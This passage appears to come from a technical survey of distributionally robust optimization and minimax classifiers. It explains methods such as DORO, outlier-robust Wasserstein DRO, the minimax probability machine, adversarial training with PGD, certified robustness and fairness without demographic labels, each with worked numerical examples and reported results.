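DORO improved on DRO in every comparison, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both CVaR and chi-square on CivilComments and for chi-square on CelebA. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across passes through the data was 11.5 percentage points for CVaR, 4.0 for CVaR with DORO, and 0.7 for ERM.

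DORO's guarantee requires ε to be at least the true fraction of outliers and the loss on clean data to have bounded moments. The second condition limits the harm from discarding real cases. If the mean squared loss is at most σ², then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality any fraction ε of the cases contributes at most σ√ε to the average loss. For CVaR, the error is also of order √ε, and Zhai and colleagues proved that no method can do better in general. But the bound applies to the whole population, so DORO can discard most of a small group without violating it.

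On CelebA, the best value of ε was 0.005, which the researchers took as a sign that about 0.5% of the data are outliers. But the smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the images, so discarding the 0.5% with the highest losses would remove more than half of that group if those images all belonged to it. Worst-group accuracy fell at values of ε above 0.005, which is consistent with the algorithm discarding real members of small groups.

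In 2018 Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could be fair to unknown groups and also robust to outliers. Zhai and colleagues answered yes. Their training algorithm did not need group labels, but they chose the settings and the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation data that had them. None of the selection methods they tried without group labels was satisfactory. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a Bayesian version of DRO. Its convergence result is also conditional, since it assumes that discarding the worst-fitting cases eventually removes the destabilizing effect of the outliers.

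### Guarding against both

In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) considered data in which every case may have moved a little and a fraction ε may be arbitrary. They replaced the Wasserstein distance with one that first ignores the fraction ε of the probability that contributes most to the distance. The Wasserstein distance between the distribution of all ten ambulance trips and that of the nine ordinary ones is 5 minutes, but the new distance with ε = 0.1 is zero.

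A ball in this distance is too large by itself, because a tenth of the probability could move any distance and make the worst-case risk infinite. Nietert and colleagues therefore keep only distributions with a limited spread around a robust estimate of the center. To score each recorded case, the dual problem takes the loss at every possible case, subtracts one penalty for that case's distance from the recorded one and another for its squared distance from the center, and uses the highest result. The worst-case risk includes the average of these scores after the lowest fraction ε is dropped. A recorded case very far from the center gets a low score even if its loss is high, so it tends to be left out.

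If the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction and the best decision's loss has a slope of at most L, the method's risk on clean data exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most a constant times L(ρ + √(dε)), where ρ is the Wasserstein radius. No method can improve on this rate in general. When the loss depends on only k combinations of the features, k replaces d in the bound.

In a simulated regression, the researchers corrupted 10% of the cases by multiplying the predictors by 8 and the responses by −64. Their method had low excess risk as long as the assumed ε was at least the true value. They had designed the corruption so that the excess risk of standard Wasserstein DRO would grow without limit as the multipliers increased. The test therefore confirms the theory but does not show how often real data are this badly corrupted.

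To achieve the best rate, the user must know roughly how far the ordinary cases may have moved, and either ε or the spread of the clean data. Upper bounds on all three still give a guarantee, but a weaker one. For the dispatcher, the bound on spread replaces the earlier assumption of resilience. If she assumes the standard deviation of real trips is at most 5 minutes, at most about 1% of them can take an hour when the rest are ordinary. If one trip in ten really took an hour, the standard deviation would be 15 minutes.

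That theorem measures performance on the clean distribution, so it treats both flaws as damage to the training data. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, instead separate the damage from the later shift. An adversary replaces a fraction ε of the training cases, and the learner minimizes the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution, without ever seeing that distribution. They propose that any combined method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to DRO when there are no outliers. They argue that many earlier models fail at least one of these checks.

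Their algorithm works for models that combine the features linearly, with a convex loss of limited slope. For these models, the Wasserstein worst case reduces to the average loss plus a penalty on large coefficients, so protecting against a shift doesn't involve giving extreme cases more weight. The average loss still depends on the clean data, but the researchers rewrite it so that each update of the coefficients needs only a weighted average of the clean features. A filter like those developed for high-dimensional means can estimate that average from the corrupted sample.

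Li and colleagues proved that the resulting error is proportional to √ε and does not grow with the number of features d, given a sample of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. By contrast, the general finite-sample guarantee of Nietert and colleagues includes a sampling error that shrinks only like n^(−1/d). Li and colleagues assume that the clean features have bounded covariance, which again limits how much a rare group can matter.

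A Wasserstein ball is better suited to small changes in many cases than to a large increase in the size of a distant group. If hour-long trips rose from one in ten to one in two, the distribution would move by a Wasserstein distance of 20 minutes. A radius of 20 minutes would cover that change, but it would also allow every trip to take 20 minutes longer.

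## Minimax classifiers before deep learning

In classification, the decision is a rule that assigns each case to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. With the *0-1 loss*, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is the error rate. Minimax classifiers from before deep learning differ mainly in what nature may choose: how common each class is, how the cases within a class vary, how the inputs change after training, or which labels go with which inputs.

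### Unknown class frequencies

Suppose a clinic uses a test score to detect a disease and classifies patients as sick when their score is above a threshold. Scores follow N(0, 1) in healthy patients and N(2, 1) in sick ones. In the training data, 10% of patients are sick, so the threshold with the lowest error rate is 2.10. It flags 1.8% of healthy patients and misses 53.9% of sick ones, for an overall error rate of 7.0%.

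Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007) explain in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* that the risk of any fixed rule is linear in the class frequencies. If an outbreak raises the share of sick patients to 50%, the clinic's error rate rises to 27.9%. The classical minimax rule removes this dependence by making the error rates of the two classes equal. Here it sets the threshold at 1, where both are 15.9%. This threshold is also the best one for the least favorable frequencies, half sick and half healthy. But if the share of sick patients stays at 10%, the minimax rule makes more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. It does better only when more than 27% of patients are sick.

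Deployed classifiers do meet this kind of change, since disease rates vary between seasons and hospitals, but the rates seldom reach the least favorable value. Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2020), in *Minimax Classifier with Box Constraint on the Priors*, therefore restrict the class proportions to a range that experts supply. If the clinic's doctors are sure that between 5% and 20% of patients are sick, the minimax threshold is 1.69. The error rate is then at most 11.2%, and it is 7.9% if the share of sick patients stays at 10%.

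When correct decisions have different payoffs, the minimax rule can be absurd. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a mailing campaign in which the worst case is that nobody will buy, so the minimax decision is to mail nobody. They minimize the largest regret instead, as Savage recommended. If a letter costs 1 and a sale brings in 10, mailing a non-buyer has a regret of 1 and missing a buyer has a regret of 9. The company then mails people so that the fraction of non-buyers who get a letter is nine times the fraction of buyers who don't.

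Often neither rule is necessary, because the new class frequencies can be estimated from unlabeled cases. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe a method by Saerens and co-authors (2002) that does this and adjusts the classifier's outputs to match. In the clinic, a threshold of 1 flags 15.9% of patients if nobody is sick and 84.1% if everyone is. If it flags 29.5%, about 20% are sick. The minimax rule is most useful before enough new patients have arrived for this estimate.

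### Unknown class shapes

*A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) presents the *minimax probability machine*. Each class has its own moment ambiguity set, which contains every distribution with that class's known mean and covariance matrix. The decision boundary is a hyperplane, aᵀz = b, chosen to maximize the lower of the two classes' worst-case accuracies over these sets.

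The calculation uses a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. Let X have mean m and standard deviation s. For any t > 0, the function (X − m + t)²/(κs + t)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 when X ≥ m + κs. Its expected value is therefore an upper bound on the probability of that event:

P(X ≥ m + κs) ≤ (s² + t²)/(κs + t)².

The right side is smallest at t = s/κ, where it equals 1/(1 + κ²). No better bound is possible, because a distribution with probability 1/(1 + κ²) at m + κs and the rest at m − s/κ attains it. So if the boundary lies κ standard deviations from the mean of a class, the worst-case accuracy on that class is

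1 − 1/(1 + κ²) = κ²/(1 + κ²).

Write μ₁, μ₂ for the means of the classes and Σ₁, Σ₂ for their covariance matrices. For a given direction a, the best boundary is equally many standard deviations from both means, which gives

κ = |aᵀ(μ₁ − μ₂)| / (√(aᵀΣ₁a) + √(aᵀΣ₂a)).

Maximizing κ over a is a conic quadratic program, like the robust problems with ellipsoidal sets.

With a single feature, class means of 0 and 4 and variances of 1, κ is 4/(1 + 1) = 2. The boundary is at 2 and the guaranteed accuracy is 80%. If both classes are normally distributed, the accuracy is 97.7%. It falls to 80% only if a fifth of each class lies exactly on the boundary and the rest lies at −0.5 for one class and 4.5 for the other. Such data seem unlikely in practice.

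This pessimism lowers the guaranteed accuracy but does not change the classifier. In *Minimax Probability Machine*, an earlier version of the work, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues showed that assuming normally distributed classes leads to the same boundary. Only the accuracy changes, from κ²/(1 + κ²) to the higher Φ(κ).

They tested it on five standard datasets, averaging results over 50 random splits that each held out a tenth of the data. They compared it with the *support vector machine* (SVM), which finds a boundary with a wide margin between the classes. The table gives accuracies in percent when both methods use a Gaussian *kernel*, a function that allows curved boundaries.

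| Dataset | Guaranteed accuracy | Test accuracy | SVM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 83.6 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Breast cancer | 92.7 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Ionosphere | 89.9 | 93.0 | 91.5 |
| Pima diabetes | 33.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Sonar | 87.1 | 89.8 | 86.7 |

Test accuracy exceeded the guaranteed figure on every dataset, but the guarantee for the diabetes data was only 33%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. These figures are not strict guarantees, because the researchers treated estimated means and covariances as exact. The 2002 paper includes a correction for estimation errors. According to Kitahara, Mizuno and Nakata, Huang and co-authors later developed versions that give the classes different importance and tighten the bound.

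### Inputs that change after training

Spam filters have real opponents. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied filters based on *naive Bayes*, a method that gives each word a score, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if the sum of its word scores exceeds a threshold. A spammer can lower the sum by adding harmless words. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units of utility for getting a message through and lost 1 for each added word, so he could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

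This game is not zero-sum because the spammer has his own costs. Dalvi and colleagues worked out the spammer's best response to an ordinary filter and then the best filter against that response, instead of trying to compute an equilibrium. Computing one would generally be intractable and would assume that the spammer plays optimally. For each message received, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. A message that falls just below the threshold because of a few harmless words therefore looks suspicious.

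One of the datasets contained 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the spammer added words. The new filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

The near-complete recovery in the first case depends on knowing exactly what the spammer will do. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows every score in the ordinary filter but doesn't expect it to change. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides adapt over several rounds. When the spammer's tactic was adding words, the two sides never reached an equilibrium. Words that helped spam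 get through in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again.

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered features that disappear after training, such as dead pixels in a camera or a keyword that spammers stop using. A linear classifier gives each case a margin, which is the sum of its features' contributions toward the correct class. Training assumes that up to K features in each case will be set to zero, and that these will be the ones with the largest contributions. Suppose two classifiers give a case a margin of 4, one from a single feature and the other from four features that contribute 1 each. Deleting one feature leaves the first with a margin of 0 and the second with 3, so training against deletions spreads the weight over more features.

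An SVM minimizes a penalty on large weights plus the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − margin). Globerson and Roweis reduce each margin by its K largest contributions before computing this loss. The sum of the K largest terms also appears in Bertsimas and Sim's budget of uncertainty, and their duality argument turns the modified SVM problem into a quadratic program.

They tested the method on 12 pairs of handwritten digits that are hard to tell apart, with only 50 training images per digit. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from each test image, its error rate rose less than an SVM's. On a public spam dataset, it beat the SVM even with nothing deleted. The researchers suggest that the SVM overfitted the small sample or that the spam varied over time. If overfitting was the cause, the method helped there by regularizing the classifier rather than by protecting it against missing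 words.

The opponent in the theory is much stronger than the faults in these tests. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels deleted at random, the best K was about 25. The researchers could choose K well because their validation images had the same deletions as the test images, but a user would have to guess how many pixels will fail. The opponent can also delete different pixels from each image, whereas a dead pixel is missing from all of them. Globerson and Roweis considered a version in which the same features are deleted from every image. It is more realistic and less pessimistic, but they found no efficient way to solve it unless the possible deletions were few enough to list.

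### Unknown labels, known averages

The remaining methods assume that certain averages in the data are reliable and let nature choose everything else about the distribution. Many of them use the *log loss*, which is −log q when a forecaster gave probability q to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who knows the true distribution P minimizes her expected loss by reporting P, and that minimum is the *entropy* H(P).

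Suppose a shop knows that its customers' ratings of 0, 1 or 2 stars average 1.5, but not how common each rating is. The highest-entropy distribution with this average has probabilities of about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. A forecaster who reports it has a base-2 log loss of 3.11 for 0 stars, 1.90 for 1 star and 0.70 for 2 stars. Each additional star reduces the loss by about 1.20, so the expected loss depends only on the average rating and is 1.30 for every distribution with an average of 1.5. A forecaster who reported probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which also average 1.5, would have an infinite loss if anyone gave 0 stars.

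Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, show that this holds in general. Let the ambiguity set contain every P with E_P[t(X)] = τ, where t lists the quantities whose averages are known. Under mild conditions, some P\* in the set has probabilities of the form p\*(x) = exp(α₀ + αᵀt(x)). For every P in the set,

E_P[−log p\*(X)] = −α₀ − αᵀτ = H(P\*).

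The entropy H(P) is the lowest possible expected loss under P, so it cannot exceed the expected loss from reporting p\*, which is H(P\*). P\* therefore has the highest entropy in the set. Under P\*, any other forecast has an expected loss above H(P\*), while the expected loss of p\* never exceeds H(P\*) for any distribution in the set. So p\* is the minimax forecast, and P\* is the least favorable distribution.

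Grünwald and Dawid trace this result to Flemming Topsøe (1979) and extend it to other losses, each with its own version of entropy. They say that they neither advocate nor criticize maximum entropy or minimax. The result shows that the two principles agree, so it justifies maximum entropy only to someone who already accepts minimax.

Applied to the probabilities of labels given inputs, the same argument leads to logistic regression, one of the most widely used classifiers. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, adapted it to *covariate shift*, in which some inputs become more common in deployment but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. The standard remedy gives each training case a weight equal to the ratio of its density in deployment to its density in training. A few cases can then have most of the weight, which makes the result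 unreliable. Liu and Ziebart instead minimize the log loss on deployment inputs while nature picks any label probabilities that match chosen averages in the training data. The solution is

P(y | x) proportional to exp[(p_train(x)/p_deploy(x)) × θᵀf(x, y)],

where f lists the features behind those averages and θ holds the fitted weights. Suppose there are two labels and the weights favor one of them with log-odds of 2. The forecast is 88% for an input that is equally common in training and deployment, but only 55% for one that is ten times rarer in training.

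They drew 50 biased training samples from each of four public datasets and tested on unbiased samples. Forecasting 50% for every case gives a log loss of 1, using logarithms to base 2. The robust classifier's loss was below 1 on all four datasets. Ordinary and reweighted logistic regression had losses significantly above 1 on three of them because they made confident errors. Both beat the robust classifier on the fourth, where patterns in the training data carried over to the test data.

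Nature can choose almost any labels in regions with little training data, even if those regions resemble the rest. This is too pessimistic when patterns carry over to those regions, but it prevents the classifier from making confident predictions without evidence. The method also needs the input densities in training and deployment, which can be difficult to estimate. Liu and Ziebart (2017) later extended the method beyond the log loss in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*.

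*Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez, 2020) introduced *minimax risk classifiers*, which minimize the worst-case error rate directly. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) developed the theory further. Their ambiguity set contains every joint distribution of inputs and labels for which the average of each feature in Φ(x, y) is within λ of its sample average τ, where λ has one tolerance per feature.

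Let h(y | x) be the probability that the rule assigns label y to input x, so that the loss is 1 − h(y | x). For any list of coefficients μ, let ν be the largest value of Φ(x, y)ᵀμ − h(y | x). The loss is then never more than 1 + ν − Φ(x, y)ᵀμ, and the expected value of this bound over the set is at most

1 + ν − τᵀμ + λᵀ|μ|.

Minimizing over μ and h together gives the classifier and an upper bound on its error rate. Some earlier methods also fixed the input distribution to the empirical distribution of the observed inputs. This constraint excludes the true distribution when inputs are continuous, and it reduces the method to empirical risk minimization (ERM) with a different loss.

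In most of their experiments, Mazuelas and colleagues set each tolerance to 0.3 standard errors. An interval that narrow contains the true average of a feature only about 24% of the time, so the bounds were estimates rather than guarantees, though they were typically within about 0.05 of the actual error rate. Wider tolerances give valid bounds with high probability, but they account only for sampling error. If the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution, the user has to adjust τ or λ to account for the difference.

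### Competition from support vector machines and neural networks

Practitioners had little reason to switch to these methods for better accuracy. In *Minimax Support Vector Machines*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2007) compared a linear minimax probability machine with a linear SVM on 11 datasets. They measured the higher of the two classes' error rates, which is the criterion the minimax probability machine is designed around. They chose that machine's settings using the test data, an advantage no user would have, and tuned the SVM by cross-validation. The SVM still did better on 8 of the 11 datasets. After they removed 90% of the training cases from one class, the SVM did better on only 5, though it usually won by larger margins than it lost by.

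Davenport and colleagues' SVM weighted errors in each class separately, so a user could control the higher of the two error rates without assuming a worst-case shape for either class. They also found the minimax probability machine somewhat unstable with kernels. That method has up to four extra parameters to account for errors in the estimated means and covariances.

Heavy computation limited the feature-deletion approach. With n cases and d features, the number of variables in Globerson and Roweis's program grows in proportion to nd, compared with n + d for an SVM. They considered it feasible for about a thousand cases and a thousand features, which means about a million variables versus 2,000 for an SVM. They also had no kernel version, because deleting a feature changes the kernel.

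*Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* describes the standard way to handle spammers' changing tactics as training a filter on hand-labeled messages and periodically retraining it on new ones. This approach is expensive, but it is simpler and doesn't require a model of the spammer's costs.

Minimax risk classifiers removed several of these obstacles but were no more accurate than SVMs. Mazuelas and colleagues compared a deterministic version with a cross-validated SVM on ten datasets, each with at most 1,055 cases. The minimax classifier's error rate was lower on two datasets, equal on three and higher on five, and the difference never exceeded one percentage point. Its main advantage was that choosing the kernel's scale took one optimization per candidate value instead of the ten required by cross-validation.

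The convex programs in this work take the features as given, whereas a neural network learns them from the data. Mazuelas and colleagues suggest using a network's last layers as the features, but those layers are then trained outside the minimax problem. The rule for unknown class frequencies was easier to combine with networks. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues trained a network to minimize the largest regret by scaling its learning rate, and *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* gives a version that works with any pretrained convolutional network.

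## How worst-case training entered machine learning

Worst-case training entered machine learning largely through people who also worked on optimization. Laurent El Ghaoui, who helped revive robust optimization in the 1990s, later co-wrote a paper on the minimax probability machine. Hongseok Namkoong, of Stanford's Department of Management Science and Engineering, co-wrote papers between 2016 and 2018 that applied DRO to sampling error, adversarial attacks and fairness.

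### Regularization as protection against bad data

*Regularization* keeps a model from fitting noise by penalizing large coefficients. In 1997 El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret showed that in least squares regression, such a penalty is equivalent to guarding against errors in the data.

Let X be a matrix with one row per case and one column per predictor, y the list of responses and θ the coefficients. Least squares minimizes ‖Xθ − y‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose the true predictors are X + Δ, and we know only that ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ. The robust problem is

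min over θ of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of ‖(X + Δ)θ − y‖.

For a fixed θ, the triangle inequality and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

‖(X + Δ)θ − y‖ ≤ ‖Xθ − y‖ + ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ‖Xθ − y‖ + ρ‖θ‖.

One particular error attains this bound. Let u be the residual Xθ − y divided by its length (or any vector of length 1 if the residual is zero), and let Δ = ρuθᵀ/‖θ‖. Then ‖Δ‖ = ρ, and Δθ = ρ‖θ‖u points in the same direction as the residual, so the lengths add up exactly. The robust problem is therefore the same as

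min over θ of ‖Xθ − y‖ + ρ‖θ‖.

If the responses may also contain errors, and ρ limits the combined error, the penalty becomes ρ√(‖θ‖² + 1). If instead each column of X may be off by up to ρ, the same argument gives the square-root lasso penalty, which is ρ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

For example, suppose three plots of land got 1, 2 and 2 bags of fertilizer, and each yielded 3 extra sacks of grain. Least squares estimates 1.67 extra sacks per bag. With ρ = 1, the robust estimate is 1.5, which fits the last two plots exactly and misses the first by 1.5 sacks. In the worst case, the first plot actually got no fertilizer, and the error rises to 3, compared with a worst-case error of 3.08 for the least squares estimate. *Ridge regression*, which minimizes ‖Xθ − y‖² + λ‖θ‖², also gives 1.5 when λ = 1.

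Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a similar result for classification. They removed the penalty from the SVM and let an adversary move the training cases by a total distance of up to c. If no hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, the worst-case total hinge loss is

c‖θ‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − marginᵢ).

Moving a case by a distance d lowers its margin by at most d‖θ‖, so the adversary can add at most c‖θ‖ to the total hinge loss. The adversary can reach this limit by using the whole budget on one misclassified case, because that case's hinge loss is already positive. Such a case always exists when the classes are not separable. The usual SVM penalizes ‖θ‖² instead of ‖θ‖, but the two versions have the same solutions once the user adjusts c.

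Earlier robust classifiers let every case move by up to c at once. With 1,000 training cases, the total movement and the penalty can both be 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues think this is why ordinary regularized classifiers often outperformed the robust ones when the noise was not adversarial. Their limit on total movement is closely related to a Wasserstein ball. Dividing the formula by the number of cases m gives the mean loss plus c/m times the steepest slope of the loss, which is the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of radius c/m.

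They also concluded that robustness is the reason regularized SVMs perform well on new data, and Kuhn and colleagues agree that the connection offers insight into why regularization works. The proof treats test cases as training cases that have moved a little. As the sample grows, nearly every test case lies within a distance c of a training case with the same label. But for ten features between 0 and 1 and c = 0.5, the proof divides the space into more than 100 million cells, and its bound is uninformative with fewer than a billion cases. The proof therefore only weakly explains why SVMs work with a few thousand cases.

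The equivalence is more useful for choosing a penalty. The standard penalty suits errors that are equally large in every direction, so it is a poor choice if some features are much noisier than others. Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the size and direction of the errors by splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

### Penalizing variance

As the riverside town example showed, the worst-case mean loss over a chi-square ball of radius r is the original mean plus √r times the standard deviation s of the losses, if r is not too large. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, used this to correct for sampling error. A model's average loss on n cases typically differs from its true risk by about s/√n, so a low average is less trustworthy when the losses vary a lot. A cautious learner could minimize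 the average plus a multiple of s/√n.

The standard deviation of the loss, s, need not be convex in the model's parameters even when the loss is. Suppose the data are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the loss of an estimate θ is its distance from the observation. Then s is 0.75 at θ = 0 but 0.71 at its two local minima, θ = −0.25 and θ = 0.25. Minimizing a function with many local minima can be intractable.

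Duchi and Namkoong instead minimized the worst-case risk over a chi-square ball of radius 2ρ/n, where a larger ρ gives more confidence. If the losses vary enough, the worst-case risk equals the average loss plus √(2ρ/n) × s, where s is the standard deviation of the losses. Otherwise it is lower than this sum, by at most 2Mρ/n for losses in a range of width M. The worst-case risk is convex when the loss is convex, so the learner can minimize it efficiently and get nearly the same penalty.

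The method helps most when some good model has a loss with low variance. The robust estimate's excess risk can then shrink at a rate of about 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ERM. Duchi and Namkoong constructed a median-estimation problem in which ERM's excess risk is at least 1/√n about 9% of the time, while the robust estimate's excess risk is almost always below 45 log(n)/n. However, that bound is smaller than 1/√n only when the sample size n exceeds about 330,000. In other problems the method can do slightly worse than ERM, because it biases the estimate toward parameters with less variable losses.

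They tested it by predicting whether the HIV-1 virus will cut a chain of amino acids in the middle. Only 1,360 of the 6,590 chains are cut. The table shows results for logistic regression on held-out data, averaged over 50 random splits.

| ρ | Average log loss | Error rate | Error rate on cut chains | Error rate on uncut chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.171 | 6.4% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.176 | 5.9% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
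| 1,000 | 0.194 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.303 | 5.7% | 14.7% | 3.3% |

The robust models made fewer errors on the rare class and hardly any more on the common one. But the average log loss, which the theory is about, rose by more than three quarters, and Duchi and Namkoong could not explain why the error rate fell while the loss rose. The largest ρ, 10,000, gives a chi-square radius of about 3.4. This ρ is far larger than sampling error requires for a single model, where a ρ of about 1.4 gives 95% confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that worst-case weighting helps rare classes than that it corrects for sampling error.

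A larger test on 804,414 Reuters news stories had a similar result. Economics was the rarest of four topics, at 15% of the stories. ERM found 67.6% of the economics stories, and the robust model with ρ = 100,000 found 76.8%. The share of stories labeled as economics that were about economics fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. With ρ ten times larger, the ball was too large, and that share dropped to 74.8%.

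### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model misclassify it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, approached the problem as robust optimization with an uncertainty set around each input:

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)].

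Here x is an image, y is its label and S is the set of allowed changes, such as changing each pixel by at most ε. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" traces the formula back to Wald. The formula is also a form of Wasserstein DRO, with a transport cost that is zero for changes up to ε and infinite for larger ones.

For a linear classifier, the worst change is easy to find. The attacker moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A neural network's loss can have many separate peaks around an image, so an attacker has to search. The *fast gradient sign method* treats the network as linear near the image and takes one step. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the image back into S whenever it leaves. In *adversarial training*, the learner attacks each batch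 of training images this way and then updates the network on the altered images.

Danskin's theorem justifies the update by showing that the gradient of the loss at the worst input is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact worst input. Mądry and colleagues had neither, but their worst-case training loss still fell steadily. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the attacks ended at very different altered images with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD will resist any attack based on gradients.

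On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.3, the one-step attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. An adversarially trained network had 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the study. The results were much weaker on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs. With ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the adversarially trained network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack. An ordinary network had 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. The smallest networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

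Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better search can only find more errors. Running PGD for longer and from more starting points lowered the accuracy on digits from 93.2% to 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The 70% figure cannot be the worst-case accuracy, since an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same gray square.

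### A fixed price and a certificate

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, wanted a guarantee that does not depend on the strength of known attacks. They started from the dual of Wasserstein DRO, but instead of fixing the radius and searching for the right price per unit of transport, they fixed the price γ and trained the network to minimize

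(1/n) Σ max over z of [ℓ(θ, z) − γc(z, zᵢ)],

where c is the squared distance between inputs. If the loss is smooth, its curvature is limited, and a high enough γ makes the expression in brackets concave in z. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. A low γ, which corresponds to a large radius, loses this property. So do networks built from *rectified linear units*, whose output has kinks. Finding the worst input for such networks is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth alternative.

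Suppose the loss is z², the only recorded case is z = 1, and the penalty on squared distance is γ = 3. The adversary maximizes z² − 3(z − 1)², which peaks at z = 1.5 with a value of 1.5. The squared distance moved is 0.25, and at that radius γ = 3 gives the exact worst-case risk, 3 × 0.25 + 1.5 = 2.25, which is the loss at z = 1.5. For any other radius r, 3r + 1.5 is still an upper bound. At r = 1 it gives 4.5, while the true worst-case risk is 4.

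Sinha and colleagues proved that, once a term for sampling error is added, this bound (the *certificate*) holds with high probability for every distribution within r of the true one, and for all models, radii and penalties simultaneously. It limits the average loss, so it does not guarantee that any particular image will be classified correctly. It does limit the error rate indirectly. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the log loss is at least 0.69. A certified log loss of 0.069 would therefore mean an error rate of at most 10%.

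They acknowledge that the sampling term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left it out when plotting the certificate. On handwritten digits, the expression in brackets was concave for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent might miss the peak and make the certificate too low. Their network resisted small attacks better than networks trained with PGD did, but it did worse than the competing networks against large attacks. Every method kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images.

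### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied groups that a model serves badly, such as speakers with a minority accent. A company often doesn't know who belongs to which group. Badly served users may leave, leaving even less data about people like them for training the next version of the model.

Suppose two groups of equal size are located at −1 and 1, and the model is a single estimate θ with squared error as the loss. ERM picks the mean, 0, which gives both groups the same loss. In each round, a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays and a fixed number of new users joins. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the mean shifts toward it, so its members stay longer and the other group's members leave sooner. The imbalance grows by about 10% per round at first, so a model that starts out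 fair can become unfair.

To protect a group without identifying it, Hashimoto and colleagues used a chi-square ball that is large enough to contain the group's own distribution. Suppose the group makes up a share α of the population P, and its distribution is G. Then P = αG + (1 − α)Q for some distribution Q, so the weight w = G/P is between 0 and 1/α, and w − 1 is between −1 and 1/α − 1. If α is at most one half, 1/α − 1 is at least 1, and therefore

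(w − 1)² ≤ (1/α − 1)²

for every case. The chi-square divergence of G from P is the average of the left side over P, so G lies in the ball of radius (1/α − 1)². A larger group has an even lower limit on w, so the ball contains it as well. The worst-case risk over the ball is thus at least as high as the risk of every group with a share of α or more, and making it small protects them all.

This radius is larger than necessary. The weights average 1, so E_P[(w − 1)²] = E_P[w²] − 1 ≤ (1/α)E_P[w] − 1 = 1/α − 1. A radius of 9 is enough to cover every group with a share of at least 10%, but the formula of Hashimoto and colleagues gives 81. A ball of radius 81 covers groups as small as 1.2%, which makes training much more cautious than intended. CVaR over the worst 10% would be even tighter than a ball of radius 9, because its ambiguity set contains exactly the subpopulations with a share of at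 least 10%. Hashimoto and colleagues preferred the chi-square ball because it was easy to optimize and did better in their tests than other divergences.

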